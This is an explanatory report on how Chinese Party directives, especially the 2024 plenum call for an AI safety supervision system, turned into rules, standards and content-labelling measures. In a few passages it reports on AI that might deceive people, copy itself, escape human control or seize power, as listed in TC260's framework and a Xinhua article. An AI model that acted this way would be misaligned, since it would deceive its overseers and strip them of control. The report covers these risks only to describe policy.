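# Communist Party directives on an AI safety supervision system in China, 2024–2026

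## How Communist Party decisions become AI rules

In China, the Communist Party sets the direction of artificial intelligence (AI) policy, and state bodies turn that direction into plans, laws, rules and technical standards. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise the safety of AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, told its top leaders that AI brings "unprecedented" risks and asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Neither statement imposed a duty on any company. Regulators, planners and standards committees had to do that afterwards, and they could choose to widen the oversight of AI products in general, concentrate on the few most capable models, or do some of each.

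### Who decides

The Party's national congress meets every five years and selects a Central Committee of about two hundred members. The whole committee meets seven times in its five-year term, in sessions called plenums (Harris, 2026, *Plenums and Plans in China*). The third plenum usually deals with economic and social policy. The Politburo's twenty-odd leaders hold day-to-day power, especially the seven men on its Standing Committee, which Xi leads.

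On the state side, the State Council is the cabinet. The two bodies under it that matter most for AI policy are the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which prepares economic plans, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees industry and its technical standards. The National People's Congress (NPC) is the legislature. The Party controls it firmly, though Harris thinks the usual label "rubber stamp" understates its work on plans and statutes.

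China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is both a Party and a state body. It grew out of the Party's propaganda system and has stood directly under the Central Committee since 2018. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes it as one institution with two nameplates. Its state name is the CAC, and its Party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission; Xi chairs the commission. The CAC has drafted most of China's AI rules, and because it is also a Party office, Party language can enter those rules more directly than it would through an ordinary ministry.

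Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. It works under the CAC, MIIT and the Standardization Administration of China, according to SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the CAC, as a March 2026 meeting agenda from SESEC (2026) shows.

### From a Party phrase to a duty

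The documents these bodies issue differ a great deal in whom they bind.

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Plenum resolution, published remarks of the general secretary | Central Committee, Xi | Party members and officials, through Party discipline |
| Five-year plan | State Council drafts, NPC approves | Government departments and local governments |
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Everyone |
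| Administrative regulation | State Council | Everyone, below laws |
| Departmental rule ("provisions", "measures") | Ministries, CAC | Everyone within its scope, below laws and administrative regulations |
| Opinions, notices | Ministries, CAC | No one directly, though officials act on them |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | State standards authorities | Anyone who makes or sells the product or service |
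| Recommended standard (GB/T) | State standards authorities | No one, unless a rule or regulator relies on it |

AI rules usually begin as a few words in a long Party document. The July 2024 plenum resolution ran to 50 pages and promised 300 reform measures by 2029. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, reads it as an abstract list of priorities without specific targets or policies. *Understanding Xi Jinping's 'reform and opening up'*, from the British think tank Council on Geostrategy, points out that a plenum normally sets the direction and leaves the detail to annual and five-year plans.

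The next step is the five-year plan. In March 2026 the NPC wrote into law the long-standing practice by which the Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan and the NPC approves it. *China adopts law on national development planning* (China Daily, 2026) gives the official account. The Chinese text, which *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) presents alongside its earlier drafts, shows more of the Party's control over the plan. The State Council must send its draft to the Party leadership before the legislature sees it, and any later change needs the Party's consent first. Departments must keep their policies in line with the plan's direction for industry. How well they carry out the plan is an "important reference" in judging their work, and officials who neglect their duties under it face legal liability. These requirements apply to officials, so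 a software company cannot violate the plan.

The state needs a law, or a measure based on one, to bind companies. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) places all legislation under Party leadership and ranks laws above the State Council's regulations, which rank above departmental rules. A bill normally goes through three readings, which take between six and fourteen months according to NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature. Regulators have therefore regulated AI mostly through departmental rules, which they can issue faster and replace if they work badly.

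Article 91 of the Legislation Law bars a department from adding to anyone's obligations unless a law, or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, gives it grounds. A Central Committee resolution does not qualify, so a regulator that wants to act on a Party phrase has to find a basis in existing law. This is why the 2023 measures on generative AI cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. When a subject falls under more than one department, the departments must issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. The CAC has usually written the draft alone and brought in other ministries as co-signatories at the end.

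The CAC's rules may not count as departmental rules, because the CAC is not formally part of the State Council. DigiChina raised this problem in 2022. The Legislation Law as amended in 2023 also allows "bodies prescribed by law" to make rules, which may settle the question.

Standards fill in what a rule leaves vague, such as how to test a model or what a label should look like. Article 2 of the Standardization Law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), requires everyone to follow mandatory standards and encourages the use of recommended ones. According to China Justice Observer's summary, *Standardization Law*, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on generative AI services that had no legal force of its own, but providers still had to assess themselves against it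 when they filed with the CAC. This made it close to mandatory for anyone who wanted to launch a chatbot.

Enforcement is the last step, but it can begin before a rule is written. The best-known CAC case concerned data rather than AI. In July 2021, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market. The CAC stopped new users from registering and ordered Chinese app stores to remove DiDi's apps. Afterwards, it proposed a rule requiring such reviews before foreign listings. A year after opening the review, it fined DiDi $1.2 billion under three laws and kept the full decision secret on national security grounds. A Chinese AI company interpreting a new Party phrase has to consider the regulator's discretion as well as the formal ranking of documents.

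### Study sessions and the reading of small words

Besides plenums, the leadership holds occasional Politburo study sessions, which produce no resolutions and set no deadlines. An expert lectures on a subject, then the general secretary speaks, and Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes a summary of his remarks. In Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a collection of short comments on the 2025 AI session, the analyst Paul Triolo says these sessions inform the leaders and let Xi signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy.

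Outsiders read the summaries and the plenum texts almost word by word because Party drafters reuse fixed phrases for years and officials repeat them down the hierarchy, so a change in wording is rarely an accident. In 2006 planners changed the word for "plan" in the title of the five-year plan from *jihua* to *guihua*, which suggests strategic guidance more than fixed targets. By then the plans themselves had moved the same way. The Council on Geostrategy notes that Party texts speak of "Chinese-style modernisation" rather than "China's modernisation", which leaves room for the idea that other developing countries might adopt parts of the model.

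Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, applied the same method to AI by comparing the summary of the Politburo's 2025 AI session with that of its first, in 2018. Both summaries included the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable", but only the 2025 one mentioned "unprecedented" risks. They concluded that Xi had emphasized existing priorities more strongly without changing them.

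Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, argued that Xi set the overall direction and acted as a backstop, while others wrote the rules. Part of his evidence was that state media had not credited Xi with directing the AI rules, though they often credit him in other fields. The rules were also less uncompromising than policies Xi had run himself, such as the zero-COVID lockdowns. Sheehan wrote before the 2024 plenum and the 2025 session, so his account may not describe Xi's role since then.

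### Safety, security and *anquan*

The most troublesome term is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually means preventing a system from causing harm through accidents or loss of human control. AI security usually means protecting the system from attackers, or protecting a country from people who would misuse the system. English translators have to choose between these meanings, even though Chinese officials can write a whole policy without doing so.

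The choice between "safety" and "security" can be arbitrary. SESEC, a European project, published two English accounts of TC260's spring meeting in 2026. In *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), the headline is that AI *safety* takes centre stage, and in *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) it is AI *security*. Translators have also rendered the 2018 phrase above as "secure, reliable, and controllable".

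Translating *anquan* as "safety" or "security" affects how English readers understand the policy. An "AI safety supervision system" suggests tests for runaway models, while an "AI security supervision system" suggests censorship and defence against hackers. The Chinese phrase from the 2024 plenum, 人工智能安全监管制度, supports either reading. *Anquan* is also the second half of the term for national security, and Xi's holistic national security concept puts the Party's political security first. The risks a document lists are better evidence of its intended scope than the word used in its English title.

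### The rules in force by mid-2024

China already had three sets of binding AI rules when the plenum met. The oldest set, on recommendation algorithms, took effect on 1 March 2022 and covers the software that decides what people see in news feeds and shopping apps. It grew out of the Party's alarm in 2017 over news apps whose feeds no editor controlled. The rules gave users the right to turn recommendations off and required platforms to protect delivery workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. They also created the algorithm registry, where any provider whose algorithm could shape public opinion or "social mobilization" must file details of the algorithm's training and data, along with an *anquan* self-assessment. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app.

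Rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, sound and video) took effect next, on 10 January 2023. The term came from the technology company Tencent, which wanted something less ominous than "deepfakes". Providers must label synthetic content that could mislead people, check users' requests and the system's output, and file with the same registry. The CAC and its co-signatories finished these rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the CAC soon decided they were not enough.

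The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on generative AI in April 2023 that would have required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard no chatbot could meet. The final interim measures, in force from 15 August 2023, asked providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. In *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China’s Cyber Governance*, Brussee attributes this change to the public consultation. The final text also exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a very powerful model and run it internally without coming under the measures, including the assessment and filing required of even a modest public chatbot.

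### Broad and frontier-focused oversight

Broad oversight covers many AI products and many kinds of harm, and a company usually comes under it by offering a service to the public. Frontier-focused oversight covers the most capable general-purpose models of the day, often called frontier models. A model's abilities, or the computing power used to train it, determine whether the duties apply. These duties address severe harms such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system.

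Two foreign laws have frontier triggers based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks, which the statute ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither law is triggered by offering a service to the public, as the Chinese measures are. But most of the European act applies broadly, and its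 frontier duties are in one chapter, so a single legal system can contain both broad and frontier rules.

A Chinese document can be classified as broad or frontier regulation by its trigger, the risks it covers and its legal force. All three sets of rules from before the plenum are broad. They are binding, are triggered by services offered to the public, and mainly address content, privacy and consumer or worker protection. Documents are harder to classify when they fit the frontier category on one criterion but not another. For example, a TC260 framework may discuss loss of control at length without binding anyone. Such a framework is not frontier regulation, but it still matters because the committee's voluntary texts have gradually become part of filings.

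Whether a Party directive caused a rule is harder to establish, and timing alone can mislead. The Central Committee's December 2020 outline on the rule of law was the first Party policy document to call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the CAC released its draft on algorithms less than nine months later. But regulators had been taking stopgap measures since 2017, and the CAC itself had helped to bring its favoured subjects to the Central Committee's attention. The outline permitted, and probably sped up, something the CAC already wanted to do. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, goes further and denies that top-down edicts created the early regime. He credits mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers. The provisions on delivery workers, which followed a viral 2020 magazine article, support his view.

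Copied wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chinese agencies routinely cite the Party as a formality. The draft AI standards plan, translated by Georgetown University's CSET as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, opens by saying that it implements the requirements of the Central Committee and the State Council. MIIT released that draft for comment months before the July 2024 plenum. It later issued the final version, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), jointly with the CAC, the NDRC and the standards administration.

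Whether a Party decision caused a rule often depends on whether the work was already under way. Wagner and Zhou doubted that the 2025 session would speed up standards much, since the standards bodies already had detailed workplans. Convincing evidence of cause would require the leaders to have made a new demand, absent from earlier drafts and workplans, that a later rule then imposed as a duty.

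## July 2024: the Third Plenum calls for an AI safety supervision system

The Central Committee adopted its resolution on 18 July 2024, the last day of the Third Plenum, and the Party published the text a few days later. The part about AI safety is one clause, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, or "establish an AI safety supervision system". No plenum had asked for this before, although the State Council had used nearly the same words in a plan seven years earlier. The clause could therefore be a new demand from the leadership or an old one restated at a higher level. Its place in the resolution and the Party's explanation of it to officials provide only partial evidence for deciding between the two.

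### Four mentions of AI

The *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) mentions AI in four of its sixty paragraphs. The quotations in the table come from the official English text, which the Institute of Party History and Literature translated for the Central Committee.

| Paragraph | Part of the resolution | What the Party promised | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
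| 8 | Economic development | Better policy and governance for AI as a strategic industry | Aviation, new energy, biomedicine, quantum technology |
| 28 | Opening up | More international cooperation on AI | Belt and Road projects, energy, tax, finance |
| 40 | Culture | To "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" | Online public opinion, protection of minors |
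| 51 | National security | To "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety, cybersecurity |

Paragraph 40 is about governing the internet. Just before the sentence on generative AI, the drafters promise to manage the media and online public opinion together, which is work for the CAC and the propaganda officials. They then promise to *improve* (完善) the mechanisms for generative AI, which is accurate because the CAC's interim measures had already been in force for eleven months.

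In paragraph 51 the drafters wrote *establish* (建立) instead. Three sets of AI rules already required some kind of *anquan* assessment, so the verb suggests that the drafters had something else in mind. The paragraph covers public safety, beginning with emergency command and disaster relief and ending with a sentence on cybersecurity and AI. This placement gave the Ministry of Emergency Management a reason to consider AI. The ministry handles disasters and workplace accidents, and it had not co-signed any of the existing AI rules. By early 2025, government plans for public safety and emergencies mentioned AI safety, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. The CAC, the existing AI regulator, kept its role because it is responsible for cybersecurity.

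In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) infers from the items listed around the clause that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He is also confident that the clause does not concern the content that generative AI produces, because the resolution deals with that separately, in paragraph 40. This second argument is persuasive, since drafters who wanted paragraph 51 to cover censorship would have had little reason to write the sentence in paragraph 40. The comparison with disasters is less convincing, because the item closest to the clause is cybersecurity, which includes many data leaks and break-ins of ordinary size.

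For AI, the resolution calls only for supervision. It uses the language of monitoring and early warning, which Xi would apply to AI in April 2025, for other dangers. Paragraph 51 calls for monitoring, early warning, prevention and control in biosafety. Paragraph 14, which Geopolitechs' *Tech Policy in the Decision of China's 3rd Plenary* gives in Chinese and English, calls for monitoring, early warning and response for risks to "scientific and technological security". The drafters seem to have been worried mainly about dependence on foreign suppliers there, since the same sentence goes on to China's ability to provide the basic conditions for research by itself.

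### Translating the clause

The Chinese term 监管 (*jianguan*) combines supervision with regulation, and 制度 (*zhidu*) can mean a system, an institution or a set of rules. Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", and China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, translates the noun phrase the same way. The official translation, "oversight systems", is milder because a government can oversee an industry by watching it, without the rules and penalties that a regulatory system usually has.

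The official translators also chose "safety" over "security". AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review* contrasts this with the English versions of some earlier documents, which used "security". It would be rash to infer much from the choice, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either, and the translators rendered it both ways within paragraph 51. They wrote "public security" and "cybersecurity" but "workplace safety" and "food and drug safety", and they used both words in "biosafety and biosecurity". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, also used both "safety" and "security" for identical Chinese words in its English version of the Party's study guide to the resolution.

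### What leaders had said before, 2017–2023

The clause's closest precedent is a section of the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 headed 建立人工智能安全监管和评估体系, "establish an AI safety supervision and evaluation system". The plan is best known for its aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In that section, the State Council called for research on AI's effects on national security and for a mechanism to monitor AI safety and give early warning. It told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the longer term. The 2024 clause drops "and evaluation" and uses a different Chinese word for "system". The documents' difference in rank matters more than these changes in wording, because a Central Committee resolution on the overall direction of reform ranks well above a cabinet plan for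 one technology.

In October 2018, at the Politburo's first study session on AI, Xi asked officials to assess and prevent the potential risks of AI and to keep it "safe, reliable, and controllable". Sheehan thinks leaders who used this phrase were much more concerned with national security and China's control over its own technology than with whether the systems behaved safely. The lecturer that day was Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper warning that an AI able to improve itself could far surpass human abilities, with catastrophic results unless people took sufficient countermeasures. The paper came three years after the lecture, so it doesn't show what he told the Politburo. In July 2024 Gao was still describing artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility.

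In September 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI, one of which was to keep AI always under human control. Sheehan calls this the first hint that worries about advanced AI were reaching policy documents. He also notes that a single ministry issued the norms as soft law, so they did not necessarily represent the leadership's views.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, China's leaders began to speak about general-purpose AI. In April 2023 a Politburo meeting on the economy told officials to attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence" (通用人工智能), to foster an environment for innovation and to guard against risks, which the leaders did not name. A month later the Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, asked for better security governance of online data and AI. The plenum's drafters would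 also pair cybersecurity with AI in paragraph 51.

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of the principles China wanted other countries to accept. It repeated the 2021 demand that AI remain under human control, this time in the general secretary's name, and supported testing AI systems according to their level of risk. China Media Project traces the plenum's supervision system to this Initiative, but the wording of the 2017 plan is closer, and the Initiative was meant for a foreign audience. A few weeks after the announcement, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit in Britain. Sheehan cautions that Beijing had reasons to sign even if its leaders did not share the fears in the text, because Chinese officials worried that other countries would shut China out of international rule-making.

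### The "100 Questions"

Xinhua's *CPC plenum documents, study guides released* (2024) reports that the Party released five books on 24 July 2024 to help officials study the plenum. The most useful explanation of the AI clause is in *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, published by Study Press and Party Building Books Publishing Press, under Question 97, on why China must establish an AI safety supervision system.

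The guide's two publishers are Party bodies. Study Press belongs to the Propaganda Department and mostly produces reading for officials, according to CSIS's *Study Press*. Party Building Books Publishing House belongs to the Organization Department, which manages officials' careers (CSIS's *Party Building Books Publishing House* gives its history). The guide has no legal force, but an official preparing for a study meeting would treat its answers as the approved ones.

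Xi's own role in the guide is less clear. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) reported that he "is said to have personally edited" it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in the talk *AI Policy in China*, credited Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee with co-editing the study materials. CSIS mentions only teams at the two publishing houses, and Xinhua's notice lists no editors. Some of the confusion may come from a separate volume of essays by ministers and State Councilors, which is described in CSIS's *Guidebook on the Resolution of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) Central Committee*. Without better evidence, Question 97 is best treated as the work of Party editors who knew the approved wording.

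The editors' answer gave three reasons for the system: AI is developing fast, high-quality economic growth depends on governing it, and China wants to lead in setting global rules. On the first, they wrote that AI could change the structure of employment, upset law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. They added that its effects would reach government, economic security and social stability.

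Almost all of that passage comes from the 2017 plan, in some places word for word. The editors kept the plan's recommended remedy, "forward-looking prevention and constraint guidance" in the CSIS translation, and took the sentence about Xi's personal concern from the 2018 study session. Officials wrote the list of risks five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what frightened the leadership in 2024.

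The rest of the answer is newer. It describes large models and generative AI as a breakthrough towards general AI. It tells officials to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and to develop and govern AI at the same time. It also tells them to assess each "disruptive innovation" for loopholes or blind spots and deal with them promptly. This is closer to a working instruction than anything in the resolution, and it would suit frontier models well, but the answer does not propose a test, a threshold or a duty to report. It cites American AI standards, European regulation and the British summit as signs that all countries are taking the subject seriously. It does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or political content.

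One line has been given too much weight abroad. The Economist translated it as a call to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety", which sounds like a warning to AI laboratories. Where The Economist has "uninhibited growth", CSIS has "extensive growth". The Chinese term, 粗放增长, ordinarily means growth that comes from using more land, labour and capital instead of using them better, and officials had applied it for decades to industries such as steel and coal. The line is an instruction to officials to put safety before crude growth in AI, but it isn't evidence that they wanted to slow the most advanced research.

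The guide is also inconsistent about AI's place in Xi's holistic national security concept. Question 97 describes AI security as an important part of the concept, but Question 95 lists sixteen fields of national security, from politics to the polar regions, and leaves AI out. The list ends with the equivalent of "and so on", so the omission may mean little.

### Real priority, old concern or placeholder

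The Economist gave the boldest interpretation, calling the plenum Xi's clearest signal yet that he took seriously the arguments of "doomers", people who fear that AI could endanger humanity. Its evidence included the items listed alongside the clause in paragraph 51 and a letter that Xi had sent in June to Andrew Yao, praising his work on AI. Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, had been warning about extreme risks for several years. Bit Wise quotes Sheehan's first reaction, which was that the clause was the "clearest indication" so far that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leaders and that they intended to act. Ng also counted it among the strongest public signals of their concern.

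These readers could also cite evidence beyond the resolution. In October 2023 Yao had co-written a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that listed human extinction among the possible results of unchecked AI. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, was another co-author. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines that AI developers should not cross, and the head of the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI also signed. On 17 July, during the plenum, Xinhua published an article about AI agents that might deceive people and escape human control, according to AI Safety in China. After the plenum, an opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. Sheehan considers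 this article much closer to Western discussions of AI safety than the official explanation.

All this makes it likely that people near the leadership had heard the argument about extreme risks, but it is weaker evidence that the leaders accepted it. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies July 2026 as the first known time Xi mentioned loss of control specifically in connection with AI, and says it is unclear whether he meant what safety researchers mean by the term.

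A more sceptical reader would see the clause as an old concern with content and security under a new heading. The best support for this reading comes from Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director and the official most likely to act on the clause. On 12 August 2024 he told Xinhua what the plenum meant for governing cyberspace. He listed developing Chinese models and computing power first, then using them across industries, then safety. Under safety he promised standards for testing and emergency response, and he wanted to prevent leaks of personal information, the generation of false information and violations of intellectual property. Apart from emergency response, the CAC was already doing most of this. But Zhuang was speaking about the resolution's internet policy as a whole, so his list may reflect paragraph 40 as much as paragraph 51.

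Sceptics also have to explain why the drafters wrote two sentences in two different parts of the resolution. If the Party had only wanted tighter control of chatbots, paragraph 40 would have been enough. The "100 Questions" guide borrowed its list of risks, which suggests that little new thinking lay behind the clause, but that list concerned jobs, ethics, privacy and diplomacy, not censorship. The guide can therefore fairly be called a restatement, but "content control" does not describe the guide or the clause particularly well.

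Finally, the clause may have been a placeholder, added before anyone had decided what to do about AI safety. Clarke and Guan (2024) found little new policy in the resolution as a whole. MERICS, a German research institute on China, gave reasons to doubt that officials would carry out the resolution's measures consistently. Later comparisons support the placeholder explanation. ChinaTalk and AI Safety in China both found Xi's language on AI risks in April 2025 much more specific than the plenum's.

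Half a year after the plenum, Chinese scholars were still working out what the system should be. Zhang and Li (2025), two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* that government should lead and also draw on markets and communities. They defended the system partly as a way to remove institutional obstacles to growth. They probably would not have had so much freedom to define it if the leadership had already settled on a design.

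The placeholder interpretation has the best support for July 2024, though it is compatible with part of the bolder one. The Central Committee gave AI safety a higher rank than before and grouped it with threats to the public, but it did not decide how much weight safety should have against other goals. Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an older Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Sheehan also notes that the leaders feared falling behind the United States at least as much as they feared AI itself.

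### What the resolution left open

Paragraph 3 sets 1 October 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, as the deadline for all the reforms in the resolution. The AI clause has no deadline of its own and no intermediate steps.

The plenum did not say who should build the supervision system. Paragraph 57 makes Party committees at every level responsible for carrying out the Central Committee's decisions in their own regions and departments. Any ministry with an interest in AI could therefore claim a part, and none had the lead. In August 2024, Sheehan described several parts of the state as already competing for AI governance. Rumours had gone around all year that China would found a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, but the government had announced nothing. Sheehan considered the creation of such a body the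 sign to watch for, because its mission and powers would show which risks the leaders cared about.

For AI, the resolution calls for a *zhidu* ("system") and does not promise a law. The term is vaguer, and a regulator could satisfy it with departmental rules, technical standards or both. Elsewhere, the resolution explicitly promises a law on the private sector (paragraph 5), a law on ethnic solidarity (paragraph 32) and an environmental code (paragraph 47).

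The clause also doesn't list any risks or describe the systems to be supervised. It would apply equally to a driverless taxi, a customer-service chatbot or the most capable model in the country. Because it sets no condition for bringing a system under supervision, it cannot be classed as either broad or frontier-focused oversight. The bodies that drafted the next documents would have to choose between the two. TC260 was the first to publish, releasing its safety framework on 9 September 2024. The committee presented the framework as a way of carrying out the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

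## September 2024 to April 2025: the first safety framework, labelling rules and standards

Three more initiatives followed TC260's framework in the nine months after the Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system. They were rules on labelling AI-made content, a set of standards for generative AI services, and an association that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Of the four, only the labelling rules are strictly binding on companies. The plenum did not prompt all of this work, much of which was under way before July 2024. The drafters had already settled the main standard's numbers by then.

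### Framework 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists 26 risks, half inherent in AI technology and half arising from its use. It matches every risk to at least one technical measure and adds ten governance measures for the state, companies and the public to carry out together. The division between inherent risks and risks from use is loose in places. For example, TC260 counts foreign export restrictions on chips as an inherent risk because it treats the supply chain as part of the AI system.

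| Group (number of risks) | Examples | One of the matched technical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: models and algorithms (6) | Opaque reasoning, bias, invented facts | Secure development standards |
| Inherent: data (4) | Illegal collection, poisoned training data | Keeping sensitive data on weapons out of training |
| Inherent: AI systems (3) | Backdoors, loss of foreign supplies | Tracking and repairing flaws in hardware and software |
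| Use: cyberspace (5) | False content, leaked secrets, automated cyberattacks | Protecting a running model from interference |
| Use: real world (3) | Faulty systems in transport or medicine, crime, help with weapons | Removing features that people might abuse |
| Use: cognition (2) | "Information cocoons", AI-made propaganda | Better tools for detecting AI-made content |
| Use: ethics (3) | Discrimination, upheaval in work and family life, uncontrollable AI | Emergency controls in key sectors |

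The last of the 26 risks is AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". TC260 wrote that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. The only technical measure it proposed against this risk was efficient emergency controls for AI in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. These controls would help a power company shut down a misbehaving system, but they would not address a dangerous model that a laboratory had trained and not yet supplied to anyone.

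TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design or make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It asked developers to exclude sensitive data in these fields from training and to get better at tracing the end users of their systems.

TC260's proposal to register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" comes close to frontier-focused oversight. The register would also include systems used in certain industries. Owners of registered systems would have to keep them safe throughout their life cycle, including research and development, a stage the 2023 measures on generative AI do not cover. But TC260 gave no figure for the threshold and did not say which agency would keep the register. It also proposed emergency plans, drills and a mechanism for sharing incident reports. This was five months before the national emergency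 plan of February 2025 mentioned AI safety and seven months before Xi asked for emergency response.

Framework 1.0 is not binding. China Media Project describes it as a roadmap, or even a wish list, for how the authorities want the industry to think. By the three criteria of trigger, risks and legal force, the framework is mostly broad, although it lists severe risks and TC260 suggested a frontier trigger without defining it. The committee kept this structure in the second version a year later and added a system for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

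China Media Project also presented the framework as the first detail on the supervision system that the plenum had called for. TC260 itself did not mention the plenum, though perhaps only because it had foreign readers in mind. The framework came out only 53 days after the plenum, whereas TC260 had taken more than four months to turn its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) into the final *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document that chatbot providers had to use in their filings. In that February 2024 document, the committee had already told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. TC260 does not say when it started work on the framework. Most likely, it had all or most of a draft before the plenum met, and the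 resolution gave it a good moment to publish.

### Labels on AI-made content

Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025) reports that the CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Radio and Television Administration released labelling rules on 14 March 2025. The rules took effect on 1 September 2025, along with GB 45438, a mandatory standard on what the labels must look like. The CAC, under its Party name, is the standard's official sponsor. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates the standard, remarks that such a standard can matter more to a company's compliance staff than the law, because it specifies what they must build.

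The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require two kinds of label. A visible ("explicit") label shows viewers or listeners that AI made the content. A hidden ("implicit") label sits in the file's metadata, descriptive data that software can read but most people never see. According to SESEC, visible labels are compulsory only where the public could easily be confused. The standard's examples of such cases are broad and include chatbots, cloned voices, face swaps and video made from a text prompt.

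Under the labelling rules, an app store must ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI and, if they do, check their labelling materials before making the apps available. When an app generates a video, it puts words such as "AI-generated" in a corner or along an edge of the opening frame. The words must stay there for at least two seconds at normal speed, and their height must be at least 5% of the frame's shorter side, or 54 pixels in a phone video of 1080 by 1920.

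The app also writes a field named "AIGC" into the metadata. The field contains the name or code of the company behind the app, a number unique to the clip, and the value 1, which means that AI made the content. The company may also add a digital watermark to the picture itself, but the standard does not require one.

When a user saves an AI-generated clip, the visible label must stay in the file. The user can ask for a copy without it, and the company may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The company must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. This exception does not cover the hidden label.

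He then posts the clip on a video platform. He must declare that AI made it and use the platform's labelling function. The platform must also check the clip's metadata, and what it tells viewers depends on what it finds.

| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label marking the clip as AI-made | The content is AI-made | 1 |
| No hidden label, but the user declares the clip | It may be AI-made | 2 |
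| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-made | 3 |

The platform then adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. An investigator who later found the flood clip could trace it to the platform and from there to the app.

The labelling system works best on people who are not trying hard to deceive. If someone cuts the opening seconds of a video, films the rest from a second screen and doesn't declare that it is AI-generated, the platform can rely only on its own detection software. The measures forbid maliciously removing labels or supplying tools to do so, but they set no fines, so regulators have to punish violations under other laws and rules.

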